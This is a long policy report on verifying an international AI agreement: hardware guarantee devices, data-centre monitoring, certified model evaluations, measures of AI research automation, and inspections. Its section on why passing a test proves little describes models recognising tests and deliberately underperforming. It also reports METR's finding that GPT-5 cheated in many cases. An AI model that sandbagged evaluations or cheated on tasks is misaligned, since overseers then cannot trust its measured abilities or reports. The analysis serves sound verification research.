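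To verify a cap on training compute, each guarantee processor would count the FLOP that its chip performed during a run. The processors would exchange signed totals, add them up and release only a statement such as "this model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train", keeping the exact total private.

If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign claims. The owners could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could set it off remotely. The enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat, because an H100 can draw 700 watts.

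A flexHEG could report on the chip, or it could enforce rules, for example by blocking training above an agreed limit unless several governments had approved the run. Each device might also need a firmware update every three months to keep working, which would let governments fix flaws and change the rules. Even a powerful state could not quickly abandon rules built into its own chips, but it could gradually escape them by making new chips without the device.

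Some violations would look the same as permitted work from inside the enclosure. If an AI model searches a program for security flaws, the guarantee processor cannot determine whether the model's user plans to repair them or exploit them. It is also unknown how much passing all data through a second processor would slow computation. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and good verification software to take several years, and early versions may be less secure.

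### Devices attached to the data centre

Attached devices can monitor chips that are already in use. The table gives the main strengths and weaknesses of each type.

| Device | What it measures | What it misses | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Data passing along a cable | Work that sends nothing along that cable | Model weights, customers' questions |
| Power meter | Electricity used by a rack or building | The purpose of the work | With very frequent readings, some of the data on the chips |
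| Sound, vibration and radio sensors | Hidden transmitters, people handling equipment | What the chips compute | The location of a secret site, nearby conversations |
| Bandwidth limiter | The amount of data leaving a group of chips, which it also caps | Training that needs little communication | The volume and timing of traffic |
| Sealed camera | Who opens or moves equipment | What the chips compute | Staff identities, the building's layout |

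Network taps are already common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests drawing a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips and tapping the cables that cross it. This suits inference because the model stays inside the group, and the traffic across the boundary includes the questions and answers a verifier wants to check. Training may involve every chip in the data centre, so the verifier would need a much larger boundary or taps on far faster cables. Amodo is testing whether simple optical taps work at those speeds.

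Power readings are more informative when combined with other data. In one set of tests, software used power, network and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work. More frequent power readings would give the verifier more detail, but a thousand readings a second can reveal private data even when a chip uses confidential computing. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest releasing only totals, or analysing the detailed readings inside an isolated computer that both sides have checked.

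A rival might work out where a secret military data centre is by comparing precisely timed sound and vibration records with its own measurements. The draft system overview proposes avoiding this by having the sensors send only an alarm.

Bandwidth limits are meant to stop an operator from joining many small groups of chips into one large cluster. One proposal would let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group but at less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it. New training methods make such limits less useful. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and the training run for one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronised copies of the model only once every 38 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of a limit that would block frontier training without also obstructing legitimate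 scientific computing.

Harack and colleagues point out that a camera can catch someone opening a rack without revealing anything about the calculations inside. But inspectors must know what is in the rack when they seal it, so they would have to examine the hardware thoroughly beforehand and return whenever the operator replaced a faulty part. Hidden transmitters are getting smaller, which makes the first examination harder.

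### Whose hardware to trust

The prover controls the building's doors, staff and electricity, so a verifier may doubt that its instruments are receiving genuine data. Each side may also suspect that the other's instruments contain a back door, a hidden feature that lets the maker steal secrets or falsify the results.

Neither side can confirm that an advanced chip is trustworthy by examining it. The chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to map them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors also cannot prove that the chip they destroyed was identical to the one still in use. According to the draft system overview, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The overview advises against repeating the attempt with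 AI chips.

Publishing designs would help, but it would not prove that the factory followed them. Petrie and colleagues want every part of a flexHEG's design to be public, and Harack and colleagues suggest paying large prizes to anyone who finds a flaw.

Both governments could watch the device being made. TSMC and Nvidia would probably not let rivals observe their most advanced production, but monitoring devices can use older, simpler chips made in less sensitive factories. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that one party could make the guarantee processor and another the enclosure, so that neither controls the whole device.

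Inspectors could also choose finished devices at random and take them apart. Suppose a government has tampered with 50 of 1,000 devices. If inspectors destroy 60, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the government has altered only one device, which could be enough to leak a model, the chance falls to 6 percent. Destructive sampling is therefore better at detecting widespread tampering than at detecting a single spy device. Seals on the remaining devices would give some assurance that nobody altered them after the inspection.

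The most promising answer may be to put devices from both sides in series, so that each government has to trust only its own. In the draft system overview, a network tap would work roughly like this:

1. A glass splitter sends part of the light in the prover's cable to the verifier's tap. The splitter contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends out the hashes.
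3. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of that output. The prover calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover's relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in its brightness or timing.
5. A third splitter shows the verifier's device what the relay sent, so the verifier can confirm that the prover has not changed the hashes.

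*If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post explaining the design, calls it the "Glass Perimeter". The isolated cluster for recomputing recorded work would follow the same principle, with separate computers for the prover, the verifier and a third party. A result would leave the cluster only if the computers agreed.

A device could still convey a little information through deliberate faults, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. The draft also leaves open how to install and power thousands of taps securely, and what kind of alarm both sides would believe if their devices disagreed.

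### How ready the equipment is

Ansari's assessment, published in April 2026, rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-level scale. The table shows the ratings most relevant here.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near term | Attestation with existing commercial features, network limits outside the chip |
| Needs research and development | FLOP meters on chips, flexHEGs, licences enforced by hardware, attestation that could resist a state |
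| Speculative | Network limits on chips, training runs that start only when several parties sign |

The mechanisms that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers most important for a treaty are in the lower half of the table, except for physical inspection and controls on chip supply. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Ansari worries that governments may lose the leverage to require these mechanisms, because advanced chip-making could spread to more countries between about 2032 and 2036.

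Deployment may take less than four years. If every new chip has the feature and computing power keeps growing at recent rates, chips with the feature would probably provide most of the world's AI computing power within two years. But the chips that existed at the start could still carry out very large training runs and would need some other form of monitoring.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a licensing system delivered as a firmware update would take about three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust, and could reach existing chips within a year. Two years later Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research. Harack and colleagues think attached devices might take as little as several months of focused work. These devices therefore seem the better choice for an agreement in the next few years.

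These timelines depend on how secure the equipment has to be. Ansari argues that it need not be tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably attack a single chip successfully, but attacking thousands would be hard to afford. The practical standard is tamper evidence, meaning that an attack should leave traces inspectors can later find. The IAEA's seals also aim for this standard.

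Few of these devices have been tested against skilled attackers. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to do so, using two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The servers will run real workloads while monitoring equipment checks where they are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. One computer will compare the readings with a signed list of declared jobs and issue a receipt. The institute's team will then attack the system.

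Lucid's targets include detecting when the chips are moved without authorisation or traffic exceeds an approved level, fixing every serious flaw found during testing, and estimating computation from power use to within 10 percent. That accuracy would be useful but far from sufficient for a strict treaty. For the earlier example cluster of 10,000 H100s, a 10 percent error over 90 days would be about three times a 10^24 FLOP limit.

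Lucid says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to expand from sixteen chips to a hundred thousand, and the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure each is installed correctly. Lucid also reports that Amodo's review of the field rates both tap installation and physical security as "not on track". Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes a separate Lucid site in Sunnyvale, California, where researchers can test power, network and physical monitoring for free if they commit to publishing the results.

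### Surveillance and coercion

A government that can switch off a rival's AI chips could threaten to do so in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Today the United States would hold most of that power, because American companies design so many of the chips. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot switch off a country's reactors. Within a country, officials could use the same controls to watch dissidents' computing or deny chips to researchers they dislike. Large AI companies might also lobby for rules that keep out smaller competitors.

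Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse". They argue that flexHEGs that only report would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. The second argument is weaker, because a device on every chip could make surveillance cheaper and more complete. A better safeguard is to limit what the device can disclose. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* supports hardware checks partly because they might build trust in AI without intrusive government oversight.

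Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve every rule that a device enforces. Petrie similarly suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, sign each licence. Requiring several signatures would also protect the system if someone stole one regulator's key.

If the United States and China both had to sign every chip licence, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, neither could enforce a pause, because each could license its own chips. Requiring a two-thirds vote in a larger group would avoid both problems, but both countries would have to accept being outvoted about their own data centres.

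Harack and colleagues describe a less demanding arrangement, in which the prover issues its own licences and the verifier monitors the system that issues them. The verifier could see which chips had permission to run but could not turn any of them off. Two governments that distrust each other would probably find this much easier to accept.

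## Verifying what models can do and how far they automate research

Monitoring a company's chips can show which model it ran and for how long, but not whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or how much of the company's research the model is doing. To determine those, a verifier needs tests of the model and evidence about how the company works.

### Certifying a test

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a trustworthy evaluation between rivals. The evaluator must test the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. They consider the problems of confirming the model's identity and protecting secrets nearly solved in theory, at least for simple tests. Measuring the right thing is a scientific problem that they expect to take much longer to solve.

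Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a model until it passes a test for knowledge of biological weapons. A certified test could work like this:

1. The company computes a hash of the model's weights and of the software that runs it.
2. The company and the evaluator run the test with confidential computing, which keeps the model and the questions secret and releases only the score.
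3. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the evaluator publishes it.
4. When the company releases the model, the chips serving customers hash what they have loaded and sign the result. If the hashes match, customers are using the model that passed.

The hashes should also cover the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because different instructions can change its behaviour. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial Microsoft service that already does something similar, with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

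Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype for auditing a model and proving the result to its users. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 inside protected areas of Amazon's cloud computers and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. A user of the finished service receives a signed statement with each answer, showing that it came from the audited model and what score that model got.

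The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. The cost was $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on AI chips with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary test, which a government could easily afford.

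A more serious problem is that the model had to be compressed to fit. The compressed model answered 51 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59 percent for the uncompressed one. If a company tests a compressed model and releases the full one, the test may understate what the released model can do and miss dangerous abilities.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several chip makers' hardware to reduce the need to trust any one maker. Each party can then believe the result it trusts most, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take one to four years to develop a secure way to prove that the same model was trained, tested and released.

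Until then, inspectors could watch the company's staff run the tests, or run them in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also compare the released model's answers with those of the tested one, or use the methods described earlier to prove which model ran.

### Models that change and models nobody releases

Requiring an exact match between hashes is strict, because even a change that doesn't affect the model's behaviour will break the match. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping a secure record of every change to a model, which would let a verifier check whether the released version differs from the tested one by only a few small changes. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as small. Brief further training can remove a model's refusals while barely changing most of its parameters, so it would be safer to repeat at least the most important tests after any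 change to the weights.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the public could not yet use. A rule that requires a test only before release would miss models at this stage. The test would have to come before a company's own staff start using a model for real work, and the verifier would also need to check the hashes on the company's internal chips.

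Without a company's help, governments can look for signs that it is hiding a stronger model. Scher and Thiergart think widespread use of such a model would have visible economic effects, except in AI research and cyber operations, where use is harder to detect. These are also among the uses a rival would worry about most.

### Why passing a test proves little

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but when the model doesn't show the ability, the evaluator may have failed to find it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. An evaluator who tries 50 times has a 61 percent chance of seeing no success, while a determined user who tries 500 times is almost certain to see at least one.

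Users may also find ways to get better results from a model after the test, such as writing better prompts, connecting it to other software or training it a little further. Evaluators can try these methods too, but they have limited time and cannot try methods that have not been invented yet. Scher and Thiergart note that a good evaluation may require training the model or examining its internal workings, which is much harder to arrange inside a sealed test than a fixed list of questions.

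A company might also submit several versions of a model and release one that passes. Suppose it submits ten versions of a dangerous model to a test that has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing each one. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. Publishing the result of every attempt would expose this. Petrie and colleagues suggest running automated tests at regular intervals during training, which would show how a model's abilities developed.

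Keeping test questions secret does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. It may have learned from its training data what tests look like, and may then behave more cautiously or deliberately perform badly. The company might not know this is happening, so a certified result could be misleading even if everyone involved was honest.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs of strategic underperformance. METR judged that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, though the review also found many cases of it cheating. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, which a rival government would have little reason to believe.

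This conflicts with confidential testing, which protects the company by releasing only a score. The written reasoning would stay inside the chip, so the evaluator could not read it for signs of underperformance. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides could jointly build an AI evaluator to run this kind of open-ended test and report only its conclusion. They estimate that a reliable way to show that a test has drawn out a model's full abilities would take one to five years to develop, and warn that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

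Tests also stop being useful when models do too well on them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

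### Measuring how much research AI does

A limit on automated research requires a measurable quantity. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) asked how to measure the overall speed of AI research, what telemetry (automatically collected data) this would require, and whether it could give early warning of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic did not propose a design for a monitoring system.

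Anthropic has since published figures of the kind such a system might collect. Its June essay reported that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, Claude also judged which attempts had succeeded, so a rival would want a different judge. In August, according to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

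*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how a company divides its computing power among activities, how researchers spend their time, and which actions AI systems may take without permission. It recommends using several together because each has weaknesses. The table lists four measures that an agreement could use, with figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The last column is illustrative.

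| Measure | Latest published figure | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by internal agents | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday at OpenAI | Record research agents as customer traffic |
| Length of unsupervised work | People intervened in over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours at OpenAI | Split long tasks, or add a token human check |
| Experiments launched without human approval | OpenAI reports more experiments per researcher, but not how many a person approved | Have one employee approve thousands at once |
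| Speed of capability gains | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | Keep the best model out of the comparison |

The amount of work done by agents seems the easiest to check, because agents run on chips that a verifier may already be monitoring. If a company mislabels research as customer traffic, checking a sample of the recorded work could reveal this. Bodkin and colleagues warn that AI use on employees' own computers is harder to track, but they expect that it would be hard for a secret project to get large amounts of computing power without the company knowing. That would help the company detect a project hidden by an employee, but it would not help a treaty body detect one hidden by the company.

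Human approvals are easy to count, but people may approve work they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose "comprehension audits", in which auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. If a tenth of a company's projects would fail, 22 audits would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failing project. The method is untested, and because it measures how well people understand the research rather than how fast it is going, a company could pass every audit while still racing to advance its AI.

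Detailed figures can also reveal secrets. When OpenAI published a chart of its spending on AI per researcher, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed a sharp rise in late July. Willison guessed that this was when employees first got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but would not show which company had broken a limit.

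### A threshold that nobody can locate

The speed of capability gains is the measure closest to what governments care about, but it is also the most disputed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will have reached it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

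In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

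METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

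Estimates of how fast a company's models are improving can be too uncertain to show whether it is complying with a limit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. If a treaty had capped the speedup at two times, Anthropic could have claimed to be complying and China could have disputed it using the same data.

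Faster progress does not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around the same time, models that reason at length arrived and reinforcement learning received more emphasis. Outsiders can track this index without access to a company, but only for models they can test.

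Controlled experiments would better establish the cause, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) tried to compare how quickly developers worked with and without AI, but 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI probably helped most.

An agreement would do better to limit something inspectors can count. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the computing used for capability research and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The waiting period would give verifiers a fairly precise claim to test, such as "No research agent used these weights before 1 June." They could check which models the company's researchers had used.

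A rule about one model may move the work to another, as happened at OpenAI in August. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The computing allocated to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI's researchers had found another use for the available chips, with no intent to evade the restriction. A limit meant to slow research overall therefore has to cover all the models a company uses.

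### Separating safety research from capability research

Most people who want to slow AI development still want safety research to continue, and AI may be very useful for it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

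An inspector watching those agents would have seen them propose ideas, write code, train models and compare results, as they would in capability research. Safety research can also produce results that advance capabilities. A better way for a weak model to supervise a strong one could make the strong model safer, but it could also improve the training of the next, more capable model. OpenAI similarly argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

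If an agreement exempts safety research, companies have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. Reviewers could approve projects in advance and check the results afterwards, but they would need considerable expertise and would see many of the company's ideas. The agreement could instead cap the computing power used for all AI-led research and let each company choose its projects. This is much easier to verify, but it limits safety work, and a company could use its whole allowance on capabilities. A cap with a separate, reviewed allowance for safety seems a reasonable compromise, provided the safety allowance is small enough that companies would gain little by misusing it.

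### Discoveries that fit in someone's head

Algorithmic discoveries, such as more efficient ways to train models, are the hardest developments to verify. A discovery may take only a few pages to describe, so a researcher can remember it and a company can keep it secret until an agreement ends. Inspecting the company's buildings cannot rule out that it has found a better training method.

Verifiers can still check some related claims. If a company declares a training run and the method it used, verifiers can recompute samples to show whether it used that method. A company can also publish a hash of a description of a discovery, and later prove that it had the idea when it published the hash. But neither check can show that the company has disclosed everything it knows.

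Small experiments are much harder to police than large ones, which leave a trace because they need many chips. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips could complete an experiment of 10^20 FLOP in a little over four hours, or about 2,000 such experiments in a year.

But small experiments may not be enough. The method that Claude's agents found for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. If that is typical, companies will need large experiments to learn which ideas work at full scale, and a cap on computing would slow them down. They could still collect promising ideas to try when the cap ended.

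A verifier may also be able to detect a discovery from a model's performance. If a company's models improve much faster than its computing power explains, the verifier can ask why. METR made a similar comparison at Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not account for the acceleration. Such a comparison can suggest that a company has found better methods, but it can't identify them or detect methods the company has not yet used.

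Investigating further could expose the method. METR found that some of the material Anthropic redacted from its assessment was hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a jointly trusted AI system might one day read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks a rule. That would keep the code secret, but both governments would have to trust the AI, and it could read only the code the company gave it.

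Secrecy may not protect a discovery for long. A summary page titled *METR* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test what Mythos Preview did. The model was poor at judging which ideas were good and tested its hypotheses too little. But if later models do better, a government that agreed to destroy its records of a dangerous method could recover the method by having an AI search for it again.

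An agreement can limit the computing power that companies use to find and apply new methods, but it cannot prove that a rival has no unused discoveries. The best evidence of such a discovery would probably come from the researchers who made it.

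## Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

A researcher could tell an inspector about an unused discovery, an order to record training as customer traffic, or a data centre missing from the register. Instruments would reveal these only if someone had installed them in the right place to measure the right thing.

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three ways to find out what people know. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. They also make tampering with monitoring equipment riskier, because a state needs engineers and technicians to do it, and any of them might talk. One expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally takes several layers of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know.

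### Routine, resident and challenge inspections

Most inspections are routine. A state declares its sites, and inspectors visit some of them to check the declaration. According to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department, Britain reports every year on plants that work with certain chemicals. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may visit most of these plants. Resident inspectors stay at one site, as the Americans did at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.

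According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any suspected facility, declared or undeclared, in another member's territory. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, part of the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows only specially designated inspectors to carry out these inspections.

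| | Routine | Resident | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors go | A declared site | A site named in the agreement | Any suspected site |
| Who chooses it | The inspectorate | The negotiators | A rival state |
| Notice | As little as two hours at some nuclear facilities | None | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| What they may open | Whatever they need to check the declaration | Whatever the agreement lists, such as vehicles leaving a factory | Whatever bears on the accusation |

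Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can also ask to see places that a state has not declared. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

An operator could delete a model's weights within a day but probably couldn't hide a large cluster that quickly. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kg, so 10,000 chips and their servers weigh about 160 tonnes. Challenge inspections would therefore be better for finding undeclared chips than for establishing what the chips had computed, unless the operator had already handed over hashes of its records.

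The draft treaty described earlier would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request is a serious public accusation. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the convention's inspectorate has handled many shortcomings with milder measures, such as informal clarification and technical help. The inspectorate can take grave cases to the UN Security Council.

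An AI agreement could avoid reluctance to request challenge inspections by giving each side a yearly quota that it can use without stating a reason. It could also make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Inspectors would then not have to guess what a refusal of access was hiding, as they had to in Iraq.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors answer an agreed question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove papers from offices, cover equipment, and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. If the host keeps a room closed, it must try to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

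Suppose American inspectors suspect that a Chinese building contains an undeclared AI cluster, and China says it is a military communications centre. The two sides could agree that the inspectors will report only whether the building holds more than 1,000 AI chips. China covers its screens and documents, and the inspectors choose 10 of the building's 20 rooms to inspect. If the chips fill two rooms, the inspectors have about a 76 percent chance of opening at least one.

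The IAEA has similar duties to the states it inspects. NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide from the US nuclear security agency, says the IAEA must arrange managed access on request, let the state respond to the agency's questions and protect confidential information. The United States also planned its own measures to protect national security information. Its *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* papers mention a document that sets out some, but not all, of these measures.

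Managed access works better for questions about hardware than for questions about software. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host log off its computers during an inspection, which at an AI data centre would hide the evidence. To establish what the chips had been used for, inspectors would need records that the host could not alter, or a host willing to show them far more than those rules require.

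### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose "whole-lab inspection", which would show inspectors almost everything. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. AI Frontiers published their essay about a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and data centres, where they could examine equipment and question staff. They would also have read-only access to nearly all of the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and computing records.

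Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that companies constantly save logs of their experiments and computing jobs. A company would mainly have to let inspectors read these records. AI agents could search them and pass anything suspicious to a person. To check a ban on autonomous AI research, inspectors might work like this:

1. They sort the company's computing jobs by size.
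2. They read the code and messages behind the largest jobs to see whether the work is meant to make models more capable.
3. They check whether a person or an AI agent started each job.
4. They compare the time agents spent working unsupervised, and the computing used for internal inference, with the agreed limits.
5. They ask the responsible staff to explain any discrepancy.

Inspectors could also enforce limits on post-training, the training that follows a model's first stage of learning. They would measure how much a model had improved and check which skills its training data targeted. Governments could then allow post-training for medicine, or to make models harder to misuse, while restricting other kinds. Whole-lab inspection seems more likely than any instrument to distinguish safety research from capability research, because inspectors could learn what the researchers were trying to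 do.

Choussat and Khoja's essay responds to sceptics who think a slowdown has to wait for better technology. The sceptics argue that rivals will only accept monitoring that protects their secrets, and that current devices of this kind could not withstand a determined state, which might extract keys from chips or use a laser to alter stored data. Choussat and Khoja agree that secure devices would be useful but argue that a slowdown does not need them. They argue that inspectors can check work logs in much the same way that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand for more than two decades. Governments could use the years gained by a slowdown to develop better devices.

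### Testing the proposal

Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that inspectors would learn a rival's trade secrets by arguing that states can already steal most of them. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or hide spyware in equipment. The essay argues that a country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway, and its rival would catch up.

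Inspections would expose companies' training methods, though companies could still withhold their model weights, since the proposal does not require inspectors to copy them. No company can count on keeping its methods from a capable state even without inspections, but a spy risks arrest and gets only part of the information, while an inspector could lawfully read all of it every day. A government that later broke the agreement would keep everything its inspectors had learned.

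The company with the most advanced methods would lose the most from whole-lab inspections, so the US government would have more reason than China's to object. China, which Salib expects to reject permanent second place, might welcome the exposure of those methods because it would help Chinese companies catch up once the deal ended. Congress would also have to depart from its approach to nuclear inspections. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* bars nuclear inspectors from research and personnel data unless the Additional Protocol requires access, and whole-lab inspectors would need both.

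Inspectors could also miss a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would look for one with chip accounting, satellite images and electricity records, but these may not reveal a large hidden cluster. This weakness matters most if the agreement sets a low training limit. Whole-lab inspectors might notice if fifty of a company's best researchers stopped coming to work, which would be a useful clue.

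Choussat and Khoja say less about staff who are ordered to deceive inspectors. The company runs the systems that create the logs, so it could leave out a computing job or tell employees to discuss it only in person. If inspectors relied on the company's AI agents to search the records, the company could interfere with those agents, so inspectors would do better to bring their own. Comparing the logs with the building's power readings would also help. Whole-lab inspection could start without new inventions, but simple instruments would make inspectors much harder to fool.

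If a government refuses to let inspectors in, Choussat and Khoja suggest slowing its AI development by force, through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors and that national security officials would resist giving up an advantage. Someone replied that nobody needs to know what a closed site is doing, because the secrecy itself would justify sabotage. They compared this with nuclear enrichment plants, where states may pressure a country that refuses inspectors and may even destroy the plant.

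That comparison is not reassuring. States have bombed nuclear plants in countries without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If each treated the other's closed military data centres as grounds for sabotage, the agreement could cause the kind of conflict it was meant to prevent.

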